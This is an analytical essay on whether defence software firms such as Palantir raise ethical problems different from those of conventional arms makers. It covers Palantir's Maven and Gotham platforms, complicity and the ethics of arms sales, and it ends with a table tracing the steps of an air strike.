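# Do defence software firms such as Palantir raise different ethical problems from conventional arms makers?

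## What do these firms sell, and what would make an ethical problem distinct?

Defence software firms are companies whose main military product is software for intelligence, planning or targeting. The best known is Palantir Technologies, an American company that Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded in 2003 to write software for US counter-terrorism analysts. Conventional arms makers mainly sell physical weapons, from firearms to missiles and combat aircraft, and people have argued for generations about when, if ever, it is wrong to sell them. Palantir and its peers now draw criticism, partly for what their software does in war and partly for how they do business. How much of this criticism goes beyond the old complaints against arms makers is less clear than it looks.

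### Palantir and its products

Palantir's revenue was $4.48 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. About 54% came from government customers, including health agencies as well as armies and spy agencies, and the rest came from companies. Gerut (2026) reported in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* that Palantir expects revenue of roughly $8.53 billion in 2026, and that in the third quarter its sales to American companies exceeded its sales to the American government for the first time, by $984 million to $953 million. Palantir is the standard example of a defence software firm, but it also works for car makers, utilities and drug companies, so the term "arms dealer" describes at most about half of its business.

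Palantir's main military product is Gotham, which combines intelligence from many sources so that users can, as the company puts it, "see, understand, and act in the modern battlespace". Foundry does similar work for companies and civilian agencies. Apollo delivers software updates, and AIP connects the software to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. US forces use another Palantir platform, the Maven Smart System, to view combined data and work through possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence and targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a period that included a war against Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to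 all of its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

All these products integrate data. A large organisation keeps its records in dozens of systems that different suppliers built at different times. An army keeps drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls and the locations of its own units and shells in separate systems. The same lorry may appear in one system as a photograph with coordinates, in another as a number plate and in a third as the driver's phone. Integration means connecting to each source, translating the records into a common form, working out which of them concern the same lorry, and putting the result on one screen, with rules about who may see what. Palantir calls the resulting model the Ontology. It covers actions as well as facts, so a user can, for example, order a part for the lorry from the same screen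 or, in the military version, propose it as a target.

The Week's *Why Palantir is fast becoming one of the world's most notorious companies* quotes a former employee who described the company's work as "really extravagant plumbing with data". Hospitals also need their data connected. In some British hospitals, staff who schedule an operation have to consult separate systems for waiting lists, theatre bookings, rotas and equipment, and Palantir has a £330 million contract with NHS England to help fix this.

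People often describe Palantir's software as dual use, meaning that it has both military and civilian uses. The description fits Foundry well but Maven badly, because although the two may share methods and a good deal of code, the Pentagon buys Maven already set up for fighting wars. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, bought software on similar terms. Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, and the government took the rights to the Maven-specific logic on top. A dual-use defence is therefore much stronger for the platform than for the finished product. Still, even the finished product does more than find targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described plans to run logistics, readiness and budget data through it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

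Maven is a decision support system, which gathers and ranks information, including possible targets, for an officer who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon would pick its own targets and fire on them. A rifle helps a soldier hit someone he has already chosen to shoot, while a decision support system plays some part in the choosing. This is probably the most intuitive reason for thinking that the software raises a distinct ethical problem, so it deserves some suspicion. Radar, aerial photographs and typed target lists played a part in choosing targets long before machine learning did.

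### Who holds the data

Customers normally supply the data that Palantir's software handles. Palantir states that it does not collect, mine or sell data, and that its platforms let customers combine data to which they already have access. Palantir (2026) made the same point in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had questioned its work for US immigration enforcement. The company wrote that each customer's copy of the software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct", so two agencies do not see each other's files merely because both use Palantir. These are the company's own statements, but they fit the product, which customers buy because they have large amounts of data that they can't use.

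Palantir sells some of its software as a cloud subscription, which runs in an environment that Palantir controls. The customer decides what happens to the data, but the data may pass through computers that Palantir runs or rents.

Data protection law distinguishes a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Palantir's privacy statement claims only the role of processor for its customers' data. That may well be correct as a matter of privacy law, but who answers for keeping a phone record safe is a separate question from who shares the blame when an army uses the record to kill the wrong person. In *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described Palantir's use of the processor label as an attempt to disavow responsibility for end uses,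 in contradiction with the company's own human rights policy. The centre is right that the label can't rule out such responsibility, but showing that Palantir is to blame for what its customers do takes an argument about the firm's contribution.

### The blurred line

Conventional arms makers also sell software, so selling it does not by itself set firms such as Palantir apart. A guided missile is useless without the code that reads its sensors and steers it. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter runs on millions of lines of code and needs regular updates for as long as it flies.

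A software firm can also lead production of military hardware. In September 2026 the US Army ordered eight TITAN ground stations, which turn data from sensors in space, in the air and on the ground into targeting information. Smith (2026), in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*, reported that Palantir holds the larger order, worth $127 million, and leads production. Anduril Industries, a younger defence company, supplies hardware and fits out the shelters for another $65 million. The Army expects to order more.

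Anduril is even harder to classify because it sells Lattice, a software platform that links sensors and drones, and also makes munitions. Singsit (2026) reported in *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW* an agreement in July 2026 to expand American production of cheap munitions that aircraft can release from a distance. The deal could mean thousands of Barracuda-500s a year for seven years, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Air-launched Barracuda-500 munitions to be produced for U.S. military*.

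The labels "mainly sells software" and "mainly sells weapons" are still useful for describing Palantir and a rifle factory. But comparing Palantir with Lockheed Martin involves too many things at once, including their customers, their executives, and the software and hardware each sells. Comparing individual sales is cleaner.

### Two objections that people run together

The Week's profile is a fair sample of the public argument. It reports that Palantir's software helps the US military plan bombing campaigns and helps immigration officers investigate individuals, that the firm's chief executive has called for universal conscription, that some critics doubt whether the NHS is getting value for money, and that European policymakers worry about relying on a firm so close to the Trump administration. All of this may be true and bad, but these are separate objections.

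Some of these complaints concern the software's *intended use*, meaning what the vendor designs and sells it to do. Others concern the *business model*, meaning how the firm earns money and keeps customers, including its pricing, support, financing, lobbying and choice of buyers. If the Pentagon's own programmers had written Maven and no company had earned money from it, every worry about how the software affects targeting would remain, but the worries about lobbying and dependence on a supplier would disappear. If Palantir sold only hospital scheduling software, on its current contract terms, the worries about bombing would disappear but those about dependence would remain.

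Defenders also confuse objections to dependence on the firm with objections to how its software is used. Many of Palantir's contracts allow the customer to leave at will. That is a reasonable response to concerns about dependence, depending on how much leaving costs, but it doesn't address concerns about air strikes. Ukraine's use of similar Palantir technology against an invading army is a good response to a blanket objection to such use, but it is irrelevant to concerns about prices.

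Objections to a product's intended use also differ from objections to its misuse. Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation in a letter that any software, product or tool carries a risk of misuse, and that it builds in detailed logs so that investigators can trace abuse. That is a reasonable response to concerns about an official looking up an ex-wife, for example. But some critics object to what the product is meant to do. In praising Maven, Stanley credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, Harper reported. Audit logs do not address the concerns of people who think those strikes were wrong, because they object to the intended use.

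### Complicity, and what a supplier intends

Neither Palantir nor a rifle factory fires on anyone, so most accusations against either of them are of complicity, which means sharing responsibility for another's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. A getaway driver is complicit in a bank robbery, but a garage that sold the driver petrol without knowing about the plan is not. Many cases fall in between, such as a garage owner who had heard rumours of the robbery.

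Critics sometimes overlook that, under this definition, a supplier can be complicit only if someone else does wrong. If an army is fighting a just war and takes proper care in a particular strike, its supplier is not complicit in any wrong, however closely the two worked together. Critics who accuse a supplier of complicity therefore have to show first that its customer did wrong.

Philosophers also distinguish between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill a family next door, foresees those deaths. A pilot who bombs the family to terrorise the town intends them. Many people think the second pilot does something worse even if the number of dead is the same, though philosophers who judge actions only by their consequences disagree. The first pilot's lack of intent is not enough to excuse the deaths. Destroying the factory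 must be important enough to justify them, and the pilot must still look for a way to spare the family.

A product's "intended use" is what the product is for, which is easy to confuse with what its maker is trying to bring about. Killing is an intended use of a rifle, and a maker who sells rifles to a country under invasion intends its soldiers to be able to kill the invaders. The same maker may foresee that a few of those soldiers will shoot prisoners, without intending it. A vendor of targeting software seems to be in the same position. It intends the army to find enemy forces, and it can foresee that some strikes will hit civilians. The distinction between what a firm intends and what it only foresees therefore doesn't separate software vendors from arms makers.

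### Three ways for a problem to be distinct

When someone says that Palantir raises a "different" ethical problem, the word can mean at least three things.

- **A new kind of wrong.** The software firm does something that makers of rifles and aircraft don't do at all. Having a hand in the choice of targets is the leading candidate. If it holds up, the existing ethics of arms sales has a hole in it, and somebody needs to write a new rule.
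- **A familiar wrong in greater degree.** Arms makers do it too, but software firms do it more, or do it more harmfully. Tying customers to one supplier might belong here. Such a claim needs measurement, because "more" means nothing until someone has said more than whom and by how much. A difference of degree can still be serious, and a big enough one may justify rules that nobody bothered with before.
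- **A familiar wrong that is only more visible.** Both kinds of firm behave in much the same way, and one of them gets the headlines. A chief executive who publishes manifestos attracts attention that the manager of a shell factory doesn't, and The Week put Palantir's notoriety down partly to Karp.

If Palantir's conduct is wrong, it is no less wrong for being ordinary in the arms trade. The sensible conclusion would be that conventional arms makers have been judged too leniently.

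### Four sales to the same army

To work out which kind of difference an objection is about, it helps to imagine four sales to the same customer, for the same war, with the same expected harm to innocent people.

| | Vendor's part ends at delivery | Vendor stays involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | *One-off rifle sale:* the maker ships the rifles, takes the money and leaves | *Supported aircraft:* the maker supplies parts and upgrades for years |
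| **Software** | *Standalone software:* the army installs a copy and runs it alone | *Embedded software:* the vendor hosts it, updates it and supplies staff |

It is important to keep the customer, the war and the harm fixed, because some objections apply whatever is sold. Plenty of people who object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military would also object to selling that military rifles. Their objection is to the customer, and it applies equally to all four sales. A pacifist's objection applies to anything sold to any army.

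If an objection applies to both software sales but neither hardware sale, it concerns the *product*. It has to rest on something about software itself, for instance that it helps pick the target. If an objection applies to the supported aircraft and the embedded software but not to the other two sales, it concerns the *business relationship*. For example, the vendor may keep helping after it learns what its customer is doing, or the army may no longer be able to manage without the vendor.

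Aircraft makers have kept up long relationships with air forces for decades, so an objection to the business relationship alone can't show that software firms are doing a new kind of wrong. At most, the wrong is a familiar one in greater degree, and it may only be more visible. A new kind of wrong would have to come from the product, or from the combination of product and relationship, in which case the objection would apply to the embedded software and to none of the other three. For example, a vendor's engineer might adjust target-ranking software in the middle of a war. An aircraft mechanic does nothing quite like that, although a technician who updates the aircraft's threat library comes close.

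Standalone software is rarer in practice than the table suggests. Palantir will license its software to run on a customer's own machines, but it sells the licence together with updates and maintenance, and its accounts treat the two as a single obligation because the software would not stay useful without them. It also sells training, configuration and continuing work on the data model, and its engineers "often manage the deployment and operation of our platforms" while looking for new ways to use them. That description covers Palantir's customers in general, including banks, so it doesn't show what its staff do in any particular military headquarters. The Pentagon seems content with this arrangement. Stanley has said that it would rather pay for a licence than own the software and worry about developing it, Defense One reported. The table includes the standalone case mainly to show how much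 of an objection would remain if the vendor were no longer involved.

The other caution is that the assumption of equal harm, though useful for sorting objections, may be false. Targeting software might lead an army to kill fewer civilians than it otherwise would, or to kill more because it finds targets faster than anyone can check them. Either result would be a moral difference between software and rifles, and establishing it would take evidence from actual wars rather than reasoning about the four cases.

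## When is it wrong to make and sell weapons?

Comparing a software sale with a rifle sale is useful only if we have some idea of when it is wrong to sell rifles. Philosophers have written less about this than one might expect. E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers*, a report on a workshop at the University of Bayreuth, notes that most scholars have studied the governments that regulate the arms trade and neglected the companies. The existing literature is still enough to build a working standard, which starts from self-defence.

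### The case for arms makers

James Christensen argued in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that the right to physical safety can justify making and selling weapons. Everyone has this right, which includes at least a right not to be killed, assaulted or tortured. States have a duty to protect their citizens' safety, and they need weapons to do so because some of the people who threaten their citizens are armed. Some states can't make enough good weapons themselves, so they have to buy them abroad, and someone must be allowed to sell to them. Christensen extended the argument to countries that could arm themselves. If it is acceptable for a country to make weapons, it is acceptable for it to buy them from a more efficient maker.

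Some people object that arms makers profit from injustice, since there would be much less demand for weapons if nobody attacked anyone. Christensen replied that the same is true of locksmiths, insurers and burglar alarm makers, and people don't object to those trades.

Pacifists reject the argument at a much earlier step. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, describes just war theory as a middle path between realists, who deny that morality applies in war, and pacifists, who think it always applies and could never permit the horrors of war. On the pacifist view, arms makers equip people to do something that is always wrong, so it hardly matters whether they supply rifles or software.

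The usual reply is that pacifism is too demanding on victims. A country under invasion would have to let the invader kill and imprison its people rather than shoot back. Most people think a woman may shoot a man who is trying to kill her, and it is hard to see why she should lose that permission if he is a soldier in an invading army.

This reply doesn't address pacifists who accept that a just war is possible in theory, but think that every real war kills so many innocent people that nobody should fight one. Whether they are right depends on how wars go and on what happens to people who don't resist, which varies a lot from one invader to another. It also depends on deterrence, because a weapon that discourages an invasion protects people without killing anyone. These pacifists can answer that arms races start wars as well as prevent them, and there is historical evidence on both sides of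 the dispute.

Worldwide disarmament would also remove the need for an arms trade. Christensen gave three reasons not to count on it: no state can bring it about, some states would secretly keep their arsenals, and any state could rearm later.

### Weapons and buyers that are off limits

Christensen used the same right to safety to argue for limits on the trade. Some weapons endanger people who have done nothing to make themselves targets. Nerve gas drifts far from the battlefield, and landmines keep killing long after a war ends. He reasoned that if it is wrong for anyone to use such a weapon, it is wrong to sell it. He made a possible exception for nuclear weapons, because threatening to use them may make their use less likely.

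Most arguments about arms sales concern the buyer. Christensen thinks that a state becomes complicit when it arms a government that kills and tortures its own citizens, and that states should also stop their companies from selling to such governments. His main example is Uzbekistan, which received many American weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US State Department's own report for 2006 described torture there as systematic. Weapons give such a government tools for coercion, strengthen it against dissidents and make it harder for outsiders to intervene. Selling them also shows that other countries will cooperate with the government however it behaves, which undermines anything the seller says about human rights.

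Governments often defend these sales as protecting their own citizens, for example by helping an ally fight terrorists. Christensen doubted that the sales make anyone safer, since arming a regime can bring recruits to the groups that oppose it. He also argued that people have a right to adequate safety, not the greatest possible safety. A child in a quiet neighbourhood, for example, has a right to locked doors at night but not to a hired guard. Even if a sale were the only way to provide adequate safety, he argued, a state has a duty to protect people only by permissible means, just as a mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child.

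This last point is the most important and the easiest to challenge. Someone who sells rifles to a brutal police force doesn't fire them, so a defender of the sale could accept the central claim and still think that contributing to harm should be weighed against the benefits. Bad governments also sometimes need weapons for good reasons. In *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), Christensen considered the argument that even oppressive and aggressive states can have legitimate security interests. A dictatorship's neighbours can invade it, and its citizens are no better off if it is defenceless.

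Sellers also have to consider that the buyer may change while the weapons still work. A state that supports rebels with its own troops or jets can call them home if the rebels start killing civilians, but if it sent rifles, it can only refuse to send more. Christensen imagined that weapons might one day come with a remote self-destruct mechanism. Software that a vendor hosts on its own computers already comes fairly close to that, so the vendor has less excuse than the rifle maker for what happens later.

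### "They could buy it elsewhere"

In September 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because Hong Kong could have bought it from the United States. Christensen named this the *inconsequence argument* in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020). It is the claim that a sale is permissible because someone else would have made it anyway, so the victims are no worse off. Defenders of arms sales to apartheid South Africa also used this argument.

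The argument appeals most to consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and so have little to object to if the result would have been the same anyway. But other people sometimes reason this way too, as an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams shows. A traveller called Jim comes across a soldier who is about to murder twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare nineteen of them if Jim kills the other one. Many people who think it is generally wrong to kill one innocent person to save several think that Jim may accept. They would not let him kill someone in the next village whom the soldier had no plans to harm, so it seems to matter to them that Jim's victim would have died anyway.

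Victor Tadros, another philosopher, changed the story so that Jim saves nobody. The soldier intends to kill one villager, and if Jim does it instead, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off than if Jim had refused, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to accept, and that seems right. Selling tear gas for profit seems closer to this case than to Williams's original.

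But Christensen pointed out that Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans, so he intends the death. Arms exporters, by contrast, usually just want the money, and their plan has succeeded once they have sold the weapons. If rebels blew up the whole shipment shortly after delivery, the exporter would be no worse off. The exporter may therefore foresee harm to innocent people without intending it.

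This seems right about the one-off rifle sale, but less so when the seller's income depends on what happens after delivery. An air force that never flew its jets would stop buying parts for them, and an army that never opened its targeting software would have little reason to renew the subscription. So aircraft makers that sell parts and software firms that sell subscriptions both need their customers to use the product. They don't need them to hurt innocent people, so they are still not in Jim's position, but they can't say that their interest ended with the sale.

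Sellers can use the inconsequence argument retrospectively or prospectively. The retrospective version is that a sale was permissible because it made no difference. This is too lenient on sellers who were merely lucky. Suppose a firm sells weapons to a brutal government when all the evidence suggests that nobody else is offering them, and it later turns out that a rival was. The sale made no difference, but the firm had no good reason to think so at the time. Christensen also described an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale was harmless.

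He thinks this official acts wrongly too. Weapons are what he calls other-affecting products. People buy a pizza or a novel mainly for its effect on themselves, but they buy weapons to affect other people, often by injuring or frightening them. Buyers also usually have a reason to prefer one supplier over another, such as price or quality. Anyone considering arming an oppressive government should therefore presume that the sale will make a difference for the worse, unless there is evidence to the contrary. His reasoning also applies to targeting software, which is other-affecting in the same way. Hospital scheduling software affects other people as well, but hospitals don't buy it to hurt them.

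Applied to a future sale, the argument is that the sale probably won't make a difference. This version is more reasonable, but much harder to establish than Hammond's remark suggests. The seller would need to know how much the buyer wants and when, whether other suppliers can deliver that much, what they charge, and whether their governments will allow it. In 2015 Britain gave a company an open licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other riot-control equipment. A government that doesn't know how much it has allowed a company to sell can't know that the sales made no difference.

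Selling weapons to an oppressive government often makes a difference, even if it could buy them elsewhere. In his earlier paper, Christensen noted that prices tend to fall when another seller enters the market, so the government can buy more weapons with the same money. Some sellers, particularly the United States, also have better weapons than their rivals. And a country that sells to an oppressor gives up its chance of persuading others not to sell.

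Software firms that advertise their products as far ahead of the competition will struggle to use the inconsequence argument, which holds that refusing to sell makes no difference because customers would buy elsewhere. If the advertising is accurate, those customers would get something worse, so refusing would make a difference. A firm can use the argument if rival products are just as good, but then its advertising is inaccurate.

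### Do arms sales insult their victims?

Even if a seller could show that the victims would suffer the same injuries without the sale, Christensen thinks that the sale could still make them worse off by causing an *expressed harm*. People suffer an expressed harm when they reasonably interpret someone's action as showing too little concern for them, and the insult hurts. In his example, two of Carol's friends have made homophobic comments to a colleague. The colleague invites Carol to a birthday party, and she declines because she will be on holiday. Carol means no harm, but the colleague reasonably takes this as a homophobic snub and is hurt.

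Legal theorists have a similar concept, expressive harm, but it requires that the person acting actually has the bad attitude, and on some accounts it can occur even if the victim never finds out. Christensen wanted a harm that consequentialists would recognise, so he defined expressed harms as harms that someone must experience.

Expressed harms matter here because they add up in a way that sales don't. If Britain fills an order for tear gas, the United States can't fill the same order, but several countries can offer to sell at once. Every two years London hosts an arms fair called DSEI, and past guests of the British government have included representatives of Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. A dissident in a Bahraini prison could reasonably conclude from the invitation that Britain cares little about how Bahrain treats its prisoners. If another country held a similar fair and invited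 the same people, that would be a second insult.

Christensen's reply does give consequentialists a reason to doubt that a sale makes no difference at all, but it doesn't come close to explaining what is so bad about arming a government that tortures people. A prisoner's main complaint about the company that supplied the handcuffs and batons is unlikely to be that it was disrespectful. Christensen himself says that expressed harms are not decisive and must be weighed against any good the sale does. He also assumes, for simplicity, that the sales he discusses do no good. Real sales might bring factory jobs or help from an ally, and it would often be easy to argue that these outweigh an insult.

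Secrecy is another problem, because people can't feel insulted by a sale they never hear about. Christensen replies that there are good independent reasons for openness, such as preventing corruption and making sure sellers follow the rules. That is true, but his argument then depends partly on those other reasons. He also accepts that Britain might have avoided the expressed harm by giving much of its tear gas revenue to Hong Kong's democracy movement, and it would be odd if that were enough to put the sale right. Finally, repeated insults probably have less effect, since a dissident may be shocked by the first democracy that courts the regime but probably not by the ninth.

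The better replies to the inconsequence argument are the more mundane ones about price, quality and evidence. People who aren't consequentialists can also appeal to the jellybean example. Christensen briefly suggested another non-consequentialist reply, that the seller treats other people's misfortune as an opportunity for gain. Funeral directors do this too in a sense, but they profit by making the misfortune easier to bear, whereas someone who arms an oppressor profits by making it possible.

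If Christensen is right about expressed harms, Palantir's publicity does a little harm of its own. A company that publishes manifestos and talks proudly about its part in air strikes will probably cause more expressed harm than a discreet shell factory whose products do the same damage.

### Byrne's four tests

Christensen was mainly concerned with governments that allow arms sales. In *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?*, Edmund Byrne looked at the companies instead. He judged the American arms industry by the standards of corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies have duties to society beyond obeying the law and earning a return for shareholders. His four tests concerned the environment, harm to people, profitability and political power.

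Weapons harm the environment when companies make, test and dispose of them, as well as when soldiers use them. Byrne's *Assessing Arms Makers' Corporate Social Responsibility* (2007) gives examples of damage from artillery testing, including to a lake in Quebec that migratory birds use. On harm to people, it concentrates on small arms, such as handguns, assault rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. These made up only about $10 billion of the $850 billion in annual world military spending, but they were the only weapons used in 46 of the 49 major conflicts of the 1990s, in which 80 to 90% of the dead were civilians.

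The profitability test is strange, since arms companies make plenty of money, but Byrne denied that this was profit in the usual sense, a reward for risking capital, because taxpayers supplied so much of the capital. Of the Pentagon's ten largest contractors between 1998 and 2003, only one won its contracts through what the Pentagon calls "full and open" competition. On political power, he argued that the industry drives the government's priorities at least as much as it serves them. In 1997, for example, the House of Representatives unanimously passed a code of conduct that would have restricted arms sales to peaceful democracies that respect human rights, but a committee of the two houses killed it.

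Byrne concluded that the industry failed all four tests. He argued that arms makers should answer for the foreseeable consequences of their products through civil liability and, for war crimes and human rights violations, under international human rights standards. In his view, the government's priorities do not excuse them.

The tests are not equally convincing. The test for harm to people seems to ignore the case for self-defence, because a company that arms the victims of an invasion could fail it as badly as one that arms the invaders. The environmental test has a similar weakness, and it barely applies to software. The profitability test is mostly a criticism of how governments buy things. Palantir would do fairly well on it because it has many commercial customers.

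The test of political power is the most convincing. It would be wrong for a company to use its influence to get its government to buy weapons the country doesn't need, even if there were nothing wrong with the weapons themselves. This applies to any firm that depends on military budgets, whatever it makes.

Halpern and Snider (2012), in *Products That Kill and Corporate Social Responsibility*, accused Byrne of ideological bias. They pointed out that defence firms make many products, including radar that isn't lethal in itself and helicopters that can deliver relief supplies. They added that firms had worked to make weapons more precise, which should mean fewer civilian deaths, and sold them to states with public purposes such as national security.

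Halpern and Snider also surveyed managers at 1,082 firms that supplied the US Army with electronics for command, communications and intelligence. These firms resemble Palantir more than most arms makers do. Over a series of questions, each manager divided ten points among economic, legal, ethical and philanthropic responsibilities. In the 166 usable responses, managers gave the most weight to legal responsibilities, followed by economic ones. Chief executives of large companies in an earlier survey had put economic responsibilities first.

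Halpern and Snider's survey is some evidence of what the managers value, but it doesn't show much about how their firms behave. Only about 15% of the firms gave usable answers, and managers may describe their values more favourably than their conduct deserves. Halpern and Snider also mention a study from 1988 to 1992 which found more ethical violations among members of the industry's own ethics initiative than among other firms. If greater precision does save civilians, their remarks about precision are a better response to Byrne than their survey.

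Arms companies also defend their sales by pointing out that elected governments approve them. E-International Relations accuses the companies of using this approval to look ethical, then claiming to be "just a business" when caught breaking society's norms. Government approval deserves some weight, since governments often have better information than companies and can claim a democratic mandate. But it doesn't guarantee that a sale is ethical, as the American government also approved of arming Uzbekistan.

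### Firearms for private buyers

Guns for private buyers need separate treatment. The maker typically sells to distributors and dealers and doesn't know who will end up with the gun. The harm is mostly crime, so neither the justice of a war nor a government's decision to fight it is relevant.

Traditional product liability covers defects, but a gun that kills someone may be working perfectly. George Brenkert, a business ethicist at Georgetown University, argued in *Social Products Liability* (2000) for extending responsibility to products that work as designed but do serious harm because of the social circumstances in which people use them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court does not hold U.S. gun manufacturers accountable* (2025), an opinion piece by Seo Yoon Yang, lists Brenkert's four conditions. The product must cause significant harm or costs, and the company must contribute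 to the process that leads to them, be able to foresee them, and be able to do something effective to reduce them.

Yang applied these conditions to American guns in Mexico. According to a lawsuit by the Mexican government, Mexico has only two gun stores, and about 90% of the guns that its authorities recover come from the United States. Yang accused manufacturers of catering to criminals with models called "El Jefe" and "Emiliano Zapata Centennial". The US government has published data on where the guns come from, so the companies can hardly be surprised. They could also set stricter standards to deter people who buy guns for others. The Supreme Court ruled against Mexico in June 2025, but Yang argues that a company can be morally responsible without being legally liable.

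Gun makers can argue that someone else chose to commit the crime. Chris MacDonald agreed on The Business Ethics Blog (2009) that another person's decision can reduce a seller's responsibility, but not if that decision is fully predictable. He gave the example of dealers who sold military-grade guns to people they knew were supplying Mexican cartels.

*When to Hold Businesses Accountable for the Bad Acts of their Customers?* (2021), a law professor's post on the blog Dorf on Law, made a harsher accusation against the same companies that Mexico sued. It accused them of intending their guns to reach the illegal market, because sales there were an essential part of their marketing strategy. If that is right, these companies are quite unlike Christensen's exporter, whose plan succeeds whatever happens to the weapons, because their plan depends on the crime, or at least on criminals buying their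 guns.

Gordon Sollars replied to Brenkert with a dilemma in *A Critique of Social Products Liability* (2003). If companies should pay for this kind of harm because that would have the best overall results, ordinary utilitarian reasoning is enough and no new form of responsibility is needed. Otherwise, Brenkert and his supporters need a fuller theory of responsibility to explain why meeting the four conditions makes a company responsible.

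This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it doesn't show that gun makers are blameless. The four conditions look a lot like things most people already consider when deciding whether someone is partly to blame for another person's crime.

The more practical dispute is about the fourth condition. A commentary from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues that gun makers can do little to prevent crime except stop selling guns, and that a black market would probably supply criminals even then. Szentkiralyi (2025), in *Run, Hide, and Fight?!*, thinks makers should take reasonable precautions even if nobody can prove that their products cause deaths. In an interview with CU Boulder Today, *Do gun manufacturers have a duty to prevent violence?* (2025), he suggested designing guns that are harder to convert into automatic weapons, investing in smart-gun technology, controlling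 distribution more strictly and ending marketing that glorifies violence.

These suggestions show that manufacturers have options between doing nothing and closing the factory. But judging whether a precaution is reasonable requires at least a rough idea of how much harm it would prevent. Otherwise, almost any precaution could be demanded, even of companies that make kitchen knives.

Brenkert's conditions are in some ways easier to apply to Palantir than to a firearms maker. A firm that deals directly with an army, and perhaps has staff working alongside it, should foresee harm more easily than a manufacturer that sells to a wholesaler, and it has more ways to prevent it. But the debate about firearms is mostly about misuse, so it helps little with objections to strikes the software is meant to make possible.

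### Guns, food and liability to attack

If someone wrongly supplies an army, may the other side attack the supplier? Christie's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* describes the traditional view in just war theory, on which combatants are legitimate targets and everyone else is immune from deliberate attack. Munitions workers have long been an awkward case for this view. Michael Walzer suggested in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that they could be legitimate targets while at work, because they make what soldiers need to fight, but that people who produce food for soldiers could not, because everyone needs food to live.

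Cécile Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, challenged the distinction between supplying an army with weapons and supplying it with food. Soldiers can't fight if they don't eat, so someone who feeds an army also helps it to kill. The kind of thing a person supplies therefore doesn't settle whether that person is liable to attack.

Fabre's challenge belongs to a wider debate about whether soldiers and civilians have a different moral status. In *Individual Liability in War*, McMahan argues that the same principles govern killing in war and killing in ordinary self-defence. On this view, whether a person is liable to attack depends on their responsibility for an unjust threat. A worker who makes shells for invaders may therefore be liable, while one who makes them for the victims of the invasion is not. Christie goes further, arguing that people can be liable even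 if they are not causally responsible for the threat. If that is true, a supplier could not escape liability just by showing that someone else would have made the shells.

Critics worry that basing liability on contribution makes either too many or too few people liable. If a small contribution is enough, an army could justifiably attack farmers and perhaps taxpayers. If only a large contribution counts, many enemy soldiers are not liable either, and it is hard to see how anyone could fight a war without wronging people. Whatever the solution, liability to attack is much more serious than blame, and many suppliers who deserve some criticism do not deserve to be attacked.

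Fabre's argument does make it harder for software firms to defend themselves by saying that software doesn't kill anyone. Food doesn't either.

### What most people would condemn

Pacifists object to the whole arms trade. Other people, even those who disagree about much else, would mostly accept that it is wrong to make or sell weapons under the following five conditions. The first two have the widest support, and all five can apply to software as well as to physical weapons.

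- The weapon can't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, as with nerve gas and landmines. Nuclear weapons for deterrence are a disputed exception.
- The maker knows, or would know if it looked at the evidence, that the buyer will probably use the weapons to oppress its own people or attack others without justification.
- The maker keeps supplying or maintaining the weapons after discovering that the buyer is using them in this way.
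- The maker could do something effective and affordable about a predictable misuse, but doesn't. There is a lot of disagreement about which precautions meet this description, especially for firearms.
- The maker uses its political influence to create demand for weapons that nobody needs for defence, or to weaken the rules on who can buy them.

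## What does targeting software add to a strike, and does it spare civilians?

Critics think targeting software differs from a rifle because it helps decide whom to attack and how soon. Palantir doesn't really deny this, but argues that the software protects civilians because an army with better information picks better targets. Both claims are easier to judge after looking at who or what does each step of an air strike.

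### One strike from start to finish

Suppose that an army using the Maven Smart System destroys an enemy lorry parked behind a warehouse.

| Step | Software | People | Munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Brings video, radar, satellite pictures and intercepted signals into one place | Decide where to send drones and what to watch | |
| Detection | Draws a box around the lorry and labels it | Confirm or reject the label | |
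| Combining data | Links the lorry to other records, such as a phone signal | Judge whether the records really concern the same lorry | |
| Nomination | Moves the lorry onto a list of possible targets | Propose it as a target | |
| Legal and command approval | Displays the evidence, and any friendly forces and civilians on record nearby | Decide whether the lorry is a lawful target and worth the expected harm | |
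| Choice of weapon | Ranks aircraft and other units by time, distance and fuel | Pick one | |
| Attack | Passes on the order | Fire, or release the bomb | Flies to its target and explodes |
| Damage assessment | Shows new pictures of the site | Work out what they hit and who died | |

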